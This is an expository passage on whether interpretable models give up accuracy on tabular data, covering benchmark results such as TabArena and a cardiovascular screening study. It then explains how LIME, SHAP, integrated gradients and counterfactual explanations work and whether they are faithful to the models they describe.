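Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested whether such results hold more widely. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. To try many settings for each method, they trained models 68,500 times, or roughly 245 times per method on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. Under that conclusion, black boxes could still perform better on some datasets, or slightly better on average.

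*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) examines a single problem, heart-attack screening, in more detail. It uses a US telephone survey of 442,067 people, 5.7% of whom said a doctor had told them they had had a heart attack, and tests how well ten models identify those people from their other answers. The models include an explainable boosting machine (EBM), several black boxes each made of many decision trees, and two tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance to handle any table.

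Earlier studies of this survey had repeatedly reported an AUROC of about 0.89. The researchers suspected target leakage, which happens when an input is a consequence of the outcome. Two of the 39 inputs were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan. Both often follow a heart attack, so they are of little use for screening people whose heart disease nobody has noticed. The researchers tested every model with and without them:

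| Model | AUROC, all 39 inputs | AUROC, two leaking inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.8925 | 0.8428 |
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.8912 | 0.8407 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 |
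| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8905 | 0.8395 |

Without the leaking inputs, TabICL would correctly rank about 844 of 1,000 random pairs of one person who had had a heart attack and one who hadn't. The EBM would rank about 843 correctly, and ordinary logistic regression 840 or 841. Removing the leaking inputs lowered every model's count by about 50, so the choice of inputs affected accuracy far more than the choice of model.

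Before running the tests, Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided to treat any AUROC difference below 0.005 as unimportant. By that standard, the EBM was no worse than any of the other nine models. It also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

This is good evidence that an interpretable model is as accurate as an uninterpretable one on one noisy problem with meaningful inputs. But it concerns heart attacks that people already knew about, and a model that recognises past heart attacks may not predict future ones as well.

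### The evidence from TabArena

The strongest evidence that interpretable models are less accurate comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to get the best out of every method. The researchers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data, outcomes that nobody would really want to predict, and data where a random split into training and test cases would be inappropriate. For most methods, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They also tested ensembles, which combine the predictions of several differently tuned versions of a method.

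The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Methods gain points by beating others on individual datasets, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten times for every loss. The untuned random forest has a fixed rating of 1000. These are the June 2025 ratings for the EBM, for LightGBM and for Breiman's random forest:

| Method | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Improvability, tuned and ensembled |
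|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 14.9% |

For a method that trails by a given number of points,

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

The ensembled EBM trails the ensembled LightGBM by 240 points. Its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^0.6), or about 20%, so LightGBM should be more accurate on about four datasets in five.

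Elo doesn't show how large those defeats are. Improvability does, by measuring how much a user could reduce the error by switching to the best method for that dataset:

improvability = (error − lowest error) / error.

Suppose the lowest error on some dataset is 100 units. The EBM, with an improvability of 14.4%, would have an error of 100/0.856, or about 117 units. LightGBM, with 8.3%, would have an error of 100/0.917, or about 109. The EBM's error is therefore roughly 7% larger, but this conversion is only approximate because the published figures are averages over 51 datasets. For a yes-or-no outcome, TabArena defines error as 1 minus AUROC. If LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.850, an error 7% larger would give the EBM an AUROC of about 0.839.

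A gap of that size could matter, because a hospital ranking patients by risk would put about 11 more pairs in every 1,000 in the wrong order. But in the heart-attack study, the EBM's improvability relative to TabICL works out at 0.6%.

Some results in the table also favour interpretable models. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have almost the same rating. Tuning raised LightGBM by 244 points and the EBM by only 34, so an organisation without the time or expertise to tune its models gives up less predictive performance by choosing the EBM. After tuning and ensembling, the EBM has a higher rating than the random forest, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction. Linear models did much worse and finished below even the untuned forest, which supports Rudin's view that they are often too simple.

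### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025, foundation models have displaced boosted trees at the top of TabArena. Such a model is usually a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. The user gives it a table of past cases, and it predicts new ones without further training. According to Prior Labs' September report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's newest model ranks first among 89 methods. Every method in the top ten is either a foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

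The EBM is therefore outside the top ten. Prior Labs does not include it in its tables of leading methods but does include LightGBM, rated at 1404 points against 1866 for the standard version of TabPFN-3.5. At those ratings, LightGBM would beat the new model in only about 7% of pairings. The EBM was already well behind LightGBM in 2025, so the accuracy lost by choosing the EBM over the best available black box has almost certainly grown.

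Ratings from different dates are not comparable, because each score depends on which other methods are included. LightGBM's improvability was 8.3% in June 2025, 13.6% in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) and 16.4% in September. It rose because the best methods improved, not because LightGBM got worse, so LightGBM's users had more to gain by switching.

Foundation models are also harder to interpret than the black boxes they replaced. When a lender trains LightGBM, it gets a fixed set of trees built for its own loans. TabPFN-3.5 uses the same 220 million parameters for loans as for unrelated data, such as concrete and contaminated hazelnut spread, and it uses the lender's past cases each time it makes predictions.

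### Why the two bodies of evidence disagree

Some of the conflict arises because Elo counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. CatBoost beat the EBM by 0.0009 in the heart-attack study, a difference no clinic would notice. An interpretable model that lost by that much on all 51 datasets would still get a much lower Elo rating. But ranking can't explain the gap in improvability, because that metric measures the size of each loss.

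Improvability magnifies tiny differences on nearly solved problems. Raising AUROC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the remaining error, but it corrects the ranking of only one positive-negative pair in 1,000. Prior Labs found that two such datasets, on hazelnut spread and Polish bankruptcies, accounted for most of the remaining improvability gap between TabPFN-3.5 and a close rival. A few datasets like these may also exaggerate the EBM's deficit.

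TabArena includes data on credit and insurance, but also on the strength of concrete, the noise of aircraft wings and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. Physical measurements usually contain much less random variation than human behaviour does, so Rudin's argument gives no reason to expect interpretable models to match the accuracy of other models on them. A lender would learn more from the results on TabArena's credit datasets than from the average across all its datasets.

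Noise also hides differences between models, because in Shmueli's formula every model's error includes the same noise. If noise contributes 90 units of error and two models add 5 and 10 units of their own, their totals are 95 and 100. One model's avoidable error is twice the other's, but its total error is only about 5% larger. It is therefore less impressive when an interpretable model matches a less interpretable one on noisy data, but the result is just as useful to people choosing between them.

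Researchers disagree about what counts as interpretable. The EBM in the heart-attack study had 37 inputs and a set of pairwise interactions. A person can inspect its curves one at a time but couldn't work out a prediction in their head. TabArena's most accurate EBM combines several EBMs, which makes it even harder to read. Rudin has in mind models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and the results for these two EBMs don't show that such a small model would be as accurate.

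Rudin's 2019 article presented three short rules, based on age and criminal history, that predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black-box models in general, because COMPAS is only one commercial product and it may be possible to build a more accurate black box.

Accuracy can also depend on which interpretable model is chosen. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on their 216 datasets, without including black boxes. When the outcome was a quantity, such as a price, the methods ranked in a clear order. EBMs did best, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. A developer who tried only a decision tree on such a problem might wrongly conclude that an interpretable model has to be much less accurate. For yes-or-no outcomes,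 the ranking was not stable, and the researchers could not reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best. The methods that did the most to keep their models small took much longer to train, which comparisons of accuracy don't show.

### Does a trade-off exist at all?

The philosophers Grote and Buchholz note that many people take the trade-off for granted although they know of no proof that it exists. By contrast, mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict. A comparable proof for this trade-off would be difficult because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition.

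Grote and Buchholz argue that there is a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only if it is impossible to have both in full and the choice between them is hard. Where the data are structured and the inputs meaningful, developers can often have both. In other cases, the choice is easy. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a black box, but scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them by experiment, so they currently have good reason to prefer accuracy. Grote and Buchholz conclude that developers can sometimes settle the matter by looking at the data and the model's purpose, without any moral judgement.

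This works for AlphaFold and for small, noisy credit datasets, but it doesn't settle the most disputed cases. Suppose a lender finds that a foundation model makes 7% fewer errors than its EBM. The foundation model would refuse fewer people who would have repaid, but people wrongly refused by the EBM could find the mistake more easily. The lender can't have both benefits in full, and deciding which group matters more is a moral question.

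Other researchers doubt that supposedly interpretable models are easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell and colleagues (2022) measured how well people understood models for two public-policy problems, for example by asking them to anticipate a model's output or pick out its most important input. People understood the black boxes about as well as the supposedly interpretable models, and the researchers found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They suggested that this was partly because extra information about a model can confuse people. If that is common, an organisation could give up accuracy for interpretability without improving people's understanding.

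Grote and Buchholz urge caution about such experiments. Participants are often students or people recruited online, with no expertise in the subject, little incentive to do well and no previous experience with the model. A loan officer who used the same scorecard every day for a year might understand it much better.

### Which property do people prefer?

Members of the public seem to want AI to be both interpretable and accurate, but to choose accuracy when they can't have both. In the seven studies in *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), participants thought interpretability mattered most when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. They were also most inclined to sacrifice it for accuracy in those conditions.

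Preferences also depend on the kind of decision. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that heard from experts and deliberated for several days on how to weigh accuracy against explanations. The jurors generally favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy. In those fields, people may doubt that the outcome in the data is the right one to predict, and an explanation gives them something to challenge.

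Professionals who use a model may weigh accuracy and explainability differently from the people it makes decisions about. *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models* (Hammann and Wouters, 2025) studied experts at a German carmaker who estimate the cost of new products. They could choose between an accurate black box made of boosted trees and two less accurate methods, linear regression and a procedure based on similar past cases. They preferred the black box in only a few situations. Explanations mattered more to them early in development, when a project was unpredictable, and when the estimated cost was far from the target.

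Hammann and Wouters attribute this to the experts' need to question and adjust the model as they learned more about the product. The experts also had to justify their estimates to colleagues in other departments, who would want to know why a part cost so much. A stroke patient doesn't have to adjust a model or justify its estimates, and mainly needs a correct diagnosis.

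## How do methods for explaining a black box work?

An organisation that keeps a black box for its accuracy can still study it by changing an input, running the model again and seeing how the output changes. Most post-hoc explanation methods automate a version of this. They fit a simple formula to the model's outputs around one case, assign each input a share of the output, measure how steeply the output changes as an input changes, or search for a change that would reverse the decision. The best-known versions date from 2016 and 2017, and analysts still use them or methods derived from them.

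The methods are easiest to understand on a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the lender adds a rule to its credit score: anyone who earns less than 50,000 and has missed a payment loses a further 20 points.

score = 600 + 2 × (income in thousands − 40) − 30 × missed payments − 20 (if income is below 50 and any payment was missed)

The applicant with an income of 45,000 and one missed payment, written (45, 1), now scores 600 + 10 − 30 − 20 = 560. The pass mark is still 620. Neither input alone causes the final 20-point deduction, so there is no obvious way to divide it between income and the missed payment.

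### LIME and local surrogates

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which builds its simple local model, called a surrogate, in four steps:

1. Break the case into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of variants by removing parts at random, and run the black box on each.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
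4. Fit a short linear formula to the black box's outputs, so that the closest variants count most.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. If a model diagnoses flu, for example, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

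where f is the black box, z runs over the variants, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²) for a variant at distance D from the original, so σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

The analyst has to choose σ, and the choice can change the explanation. In a simplified version for the lender, only the applicant's income varies and the three variants have equal weight. At incomes of 43, 45 and 47, the scores are 556, 560 and 564, so the fitted line rises by 2 points per thousand. At incomes of 40, 45 and 50, the scores are 550, 560 and 590, because the 20-point penalty doesn't apply to the last variant. The fitted line now rises by 4 points per thousand, so income looks twice as important.

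The analyst also chooses how to divide the input into parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Removing patches of the image will never reveal the reason, because the tint covers the whole image.

LIME takes longer when the black box is slower to run. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of variants adds uncertainty. Two runs on the same case may therefore produce different coefficients.

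*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced anchors, which replace the linear formula with a rule. The rule's precision is the share of variants satisfying it that get the same output as the original case, and its coverage is the share of cases it applies to. *MAnchors* (2025) formulates the search as finding the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably reach a chosen precision. "Income below 50,000" is a perfect anchor for the applicant's refusal, since nobody on that income reaches 620 even with a clean record. The rule doesn't mention the missed payment, although that also lowered the score. In ISO/IEC's terms, the rule is a justification and may leave out part of the rationale.

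### SHAP and the choice of reference

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number per input. They then set three conditions for those numbers:

- They must add up to the model's actual output. The second LIME line above fails this test, because it puts the applicant at about 567 instead of 560.
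- An absent input must get zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number must not fall.

Only one set of numbers meets all three conditions. These are the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

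Here d is the number of inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when inputs are added in random order. The second bracket is the change in the output when i is added to S. An input's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when it is added, over all possible orders.

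Few models can run with an input missing, so the analyst needs a substitute value, which can come from a reference applicant. The table starts with that applicant's score and switches the inputs to the real applicant's values, one at a time and in both orders.

| Reference applicant | Order | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0), score 620 | Income first | −10 | −50 |
| | Missed payment first | −30 | −30 |
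| | **Shapley value** | **−20** | **−40** |
| (70, 0), score 660 | Income first | −50 | −50 |
| | Missed payment first | −70 | −30 |
| | **Shapley value** | **−60** | **−40** |

The missed payment is the main reason the applicant failed when they are compared with someone who just passes, but their income is the main reason when they are compared with someone earning 70,000. Both calculations are correct for the same model and applicant, because the first accounts for a gap of 60 points and the second for a gap of 100.

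A lender can also use many references. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that the result is the average of the attributions computed against each reference separately. If the lender weights (50, 0) and (70, 0) equally, income and the missed payment both get −40, so there is no longer a main reason.

Merrick and Taly found a similar effect with a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club. It rejected a high-income borrower after predicting a default risk of 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When they compared the borrower only with accepted applicants, the contributions rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor both times, but the first comparison would have suggested that the borrower's income and debts were irrelevant.

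Averaging can also hide an important input. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the time of day got an average attribution of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, even though it mattered more than any other input in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction in some comparisons and lowered it in others, so these effects cancelled out.

### Filling in the missing inputs

When analysts average over the data, they usually fill in missing inputs in one of two ways. The marginal method, also called interventional, draws them from the whole dataset and ignores the inputs that are present:

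v(S) = average of f(applicant's values for S, other inputs drawn from everybody).

The conditional method, also called observational, draws them only from people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S:

v(S) = average of f(X) among people whose inputs in S match the applicant's.

The two methods agree when the inputs are independent, which is rare in data about people. Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a removal company whose model recommends every man and no women. In its data, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. A man who lifts well gets an output of 1, compared with an average of 0.9. The marginal method attributes the whole 0.1 to his sex. The conditional method attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting ability, even though the model doesn't use lifting ability, because anyone who knows that an applicant lifts well can infer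 that he is a man.

The marginal method has a different weakness. To calculate the share for lifting, it runs the model on women who lift well, even though the data include none. A complex model may behave strangely on combinations absent from its training data.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal method. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages, but to make the calculation practical they allowed analysts to assume that inputs are independent, which turns it into the marginal method. Janzing and colleagues consider this approximation conceptually right and the definition wrong. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither method is right in general and that the choice depends on the purpose. For a refused applicant who wants to know how the model used their file, the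 marginal method seems the better choice, since it never attributes the decision to an input the model doesn't use.

The proof that Shapley values are unique applies only once the analyst has fixed the value function v. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes several ways of doing that, so the proof does not mean that there is only one correct explanation.

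Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The number of groups doubles with each additional input, so a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, runs the black box on a sample of the groups. It then fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the result estimates the Shapley values. A later method, TreeSHAP, calculates exact values for models made of decision trees by following their branches. Its computation grows with the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth, a product of 230,400 for 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms.

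Sampling saves time but can make the results too imprecise to use. When Merrick and Taly used 100 random references for the bicycle model, the 95% confidence interval for the time of day's contribution ran from −36 to 15, so they couldn't tell whether the time of day had raised or lowered the prediction.

### Gradients

The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly. Developers need gradients to train neural networks, so their software already computes them, and a basic gradient explanation takes only one pass backwards through the network. For the applicant at (45, 1), the gradient for income is 2 points per thousand. This is correct but not very helpful, because it doesn't include the 20 extra points added at 50,000. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient method, and the narrow LIME line above also had a slope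 of 2.

Gradients are most misleading where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a small network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, although it accounts for the entire output. Their solution, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual case x and collects the gradients on the way:

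attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for i along the line.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

The attributions are guaranteed to add up to the change in the output only if the output is continuous, and the credit score isn't. From (50, 0) to (45, 1), integrated gradients would assign −10 to income and −30 to the missed payment, a total of −40, although the score falls by 60. The other 20 points of the fall come from a jump, which has no gradient. Standard decision trees change their outputs only in jumps, so the method is useless for boosted trees or random forests.

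As with SHAP, the analyst must choose a baseline to compare the case with. But even with the same baseline, the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. For large networks, integrated gradients need much less computation than Shapley values, as they take only 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

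### Counterfactual explanations

An attribution of −40 for a missed payment doesn't tell the applicant how to get a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. To find it, they look for an altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

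Here x is the applicant, y′ is the output they want (a score of 620), and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The analyst solves for x′ repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. Starting from several random points often leads to several solutions, which the analyst can offer as alternatives.

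The applicant can reach exactly 620 with an income of 50,000 and no missed payment, or with an income of 65,000 and one missed payment. These are the same two ways as under the original score, because neither triggers the new penalty.

Which counterfactual is closer depends on how many thousands of income count as much as one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, its typical distance from the median in the data, and adding the results. Suppose this deviation is 1 for missed payments and 10 for income. The first counterfactual is then at a distance of 5/10 + 1/1 = 1.5 and the second at 20/10 = 2, so a lender reporting only the closest would mention both the income and the missed payment. If borrowers' incomes vary more and the deviation is 20, the distances are 1.25 and 1, and the lender would mention income alone. If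 most borrowers have never missed a payment, the deviation for missed payments is zero, and the analyst has to find another scale because the formula would divide by zero.

Wachter and colleagues showed that a poor choice of distance can produce impossible answers. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from race, previous grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted mark. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When the distance treated a grade point and an exam point as equal, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. After they rescaled each input by its spread, it returned 2.9 and 34.1. The search also gave this student a race of −1 before they restricted race to its two recorded values, 0 and 1.

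The analyst must therefore specify which inputs may change and which values are possible. This matters even more for images, because the same kind of search can find changes that are too small for people to notice but still make a classifier mislabel a picture. The search can also return changes that a person couldn't carry out, unless the analyst adds constraints that exclude them.

The amount of computation the search takes is not fixed. The search must be run repeatedly from different starting points, and the version that Wachter and colleagues used also requires gradients, so a lender with a tree-based model would need a different search method.

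### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reviewed 30 recent surveys covering more than 100 explanation algorithms. About 82% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than five surveys. LIME, SHAP, anchors and DiCE were among the few that appeared in at least ten. DiCE is a counterfactual tool that looks for several different solutions in a single search, but it starts from random points, and Sovrano and colleagues gave it their lowest score for stability.

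In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe TreeSHAP with the marginal method as the current default for tabular data, supplemented by the conditional version when inputs are closely linked. They consider LIME and Kernel SHAP competitive for non-tree models. For images, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM remain common. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a completely black image as the baseline for integrated gradients, but Sarpong and Commey call that choice almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. One reason is that a black pixel is no distance from a black baseline, so the formula gives it zero attribution even if the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely unsolved.

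Sarpong and Commey also want anyone who publishes attributions to state the reference they used and how they filled in missing inputs. A refused applicant would need the same information to interpret "−40 for the missed payment".

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* that almost all existing counterfactual methods produce one altered case, whereas newer interval methods give a lower and an upper limit for each input. With an interval method, the lender could tell the applicant that they would pass with no missed payments and any income between 50,000 and 60,000.

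These defaults are hard to use with the newest tabular models. TreeSHAP works only on models made of trees, so it cannot explain a foundation model such as TabICL, and Kernel SHAP has to run the model many times. In the heart-attack study, TabICL took about 0.013 seconds per person. If Kernel SHAP tried 2,000 groups of inputs and filled in the other inputs from 100 reference people each time, it would need 200,000 predictions. At that speed, explaining one person's result would take about 43 minutes.

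## Are these explanations true of the model?

LIME, SHAP and the other methods return an explanation for any model, whether or not the explanation is true of that model. They do well on simple models, such as additive ones, but they can badly mislead people about complex models, and people can't tell from the explanation alone when this has happened.

Faithfulness is hard to test, because anyone who already knew what a black box computes wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers have therefore tested it indirectly, by damaging models to see whether the explanations change, comparing explanation methods with one another, trying the methods on models they could already read, and looking for mathematical limits.

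### Damaging the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods for producing saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. In one test, they replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, working back from the output layer to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

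The researchers tested the methods on a large network trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the networks' layers were randomized. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. The researchers also tried it on a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The maps for the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in an image without using a model.

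With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions stopped matching the original almost at once. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Someone glancing at the map would probably think the method was still working.

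In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that these failures may come from the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of an untrained network may well do the same. In one of the tasks they designed to avoid this problem, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one.

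So Guided Backprop does depend on the model, at least on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backprop, and that passing them is not enough to recommend any method. Their criticism is fair, but it wouldn't help a doctor looking at the bone X-ray. The map there would have looked the same if the network had learned nothing, so it can't be evidence of what the network learned.

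### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction after seeing the first explanation but not the second.

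Krishna and colleagues turned the data scientists' complaints into measurements. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. If two top-five lists share three inputs, their feature agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions also require the shared inputs to have the same rank or the same sign. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across different kinds of model and data.

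They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

However, two explanations can disagree and both be correct. In the credit score example with the extra 20-point penalty, the narrow LIME line gives income a coefficient of +2 for the applicant earning 45,000, because earning more raises the score. SHAP gives income a value of −20, because this applicant earns less than the reference applicant, who earns 50,000. Both numbers are right, but a data scientist who compared their signs would record a conflict.

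Explanation methods can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. This would spare data scientists some frustration, but the extra agreement is reassuring only if the training also makes the network easier to explain correctly.

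Some disagreement between explanations comes from the models, and no explanation method can remove it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof relies on the Rashomon effect, in which models that predict equally well use their inputs differently. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, and a lender trains its model twice on the same loans. One model may lean more on income and the other on savings. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by leaving the order of the two open, which makes it incomplete. A lender that retrains its model every month may therefore give similar applicants different main reasons,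 even though each was true of the model in use at the time.

### Checking against a known answer

A more direct test uses a model that people can already read. In their heart-attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked post-hoc methods against the EBM's exact ranking of its inputs. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of inputs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

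| Method | Model explained | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples | XGBoost | 0.884 | 94% |
| Kernel SHAP, 500 samples | EBM | 0.870 | 94% |
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | EBM | 0.724 | 86% |
| LIME, best result | EBM | about 0.626 | 81% |

SHAP came close to the truth once it had enough samples, while LIME stopped improving well short of it. LIME's ten most important inputs and the true ten had a Jaccard index of 0.45, which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as misidentifying roughly half of the strongest inputs, but two lists of ten with that index share about six inputs, so LIME missed about four.

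The TreeSHAP row is weak evidence about faithfulness because the researchers compared an explanation of XGBoost with the workings of a different model, and XGBoost may rank the inputs differently. LIME may have scored low even if its explanations are accurate, because its coefficients measure how steeply the output changes with each input, and an input with a steep effect can still contribute little in most cases. All four figures concern rankings across the whole population. Errors about individual patients can cancel out in such a ranking, so a method could score well here and still give one patient a wrong explanation.

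The EBM is also an easy case because it is nearly additive, and SHAP should do best on such models. The models that most need explaining are much more complicated.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues suspected that no method could succeed on those complicated models, and in 2025 they proved a version of this. They began by asking what a reader learns from an explanation. "We refused you because your score was below the pass mark" is faithful but tells the applicant nothing new, so faithfulness alone is too low a standard.

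Suppose an applicant knows only the general type of model the lender uses, such as a decision tree. Many different trees could have produced the applicant's score, and an explanation rules some of them out. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining set of functions is less complex than the original set. Counting the excluded functions wouldn't be enough, because an explanation might exclude a few odd ones and leave a set that could still behave in almost any way.

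They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit pure chance. Pick n random cases and give each a label σ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Then find the function in the set F that matches those labels best, and average the result over many repetitions:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

This quantity is called the Rademacher complexity. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set flexible enough to match any labels scores 1, while a set containing a single function scores 0. An explanation is informative when

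Rₙ(functions with the same prediction and explanation) < Rₙ(functions with the same prediction).

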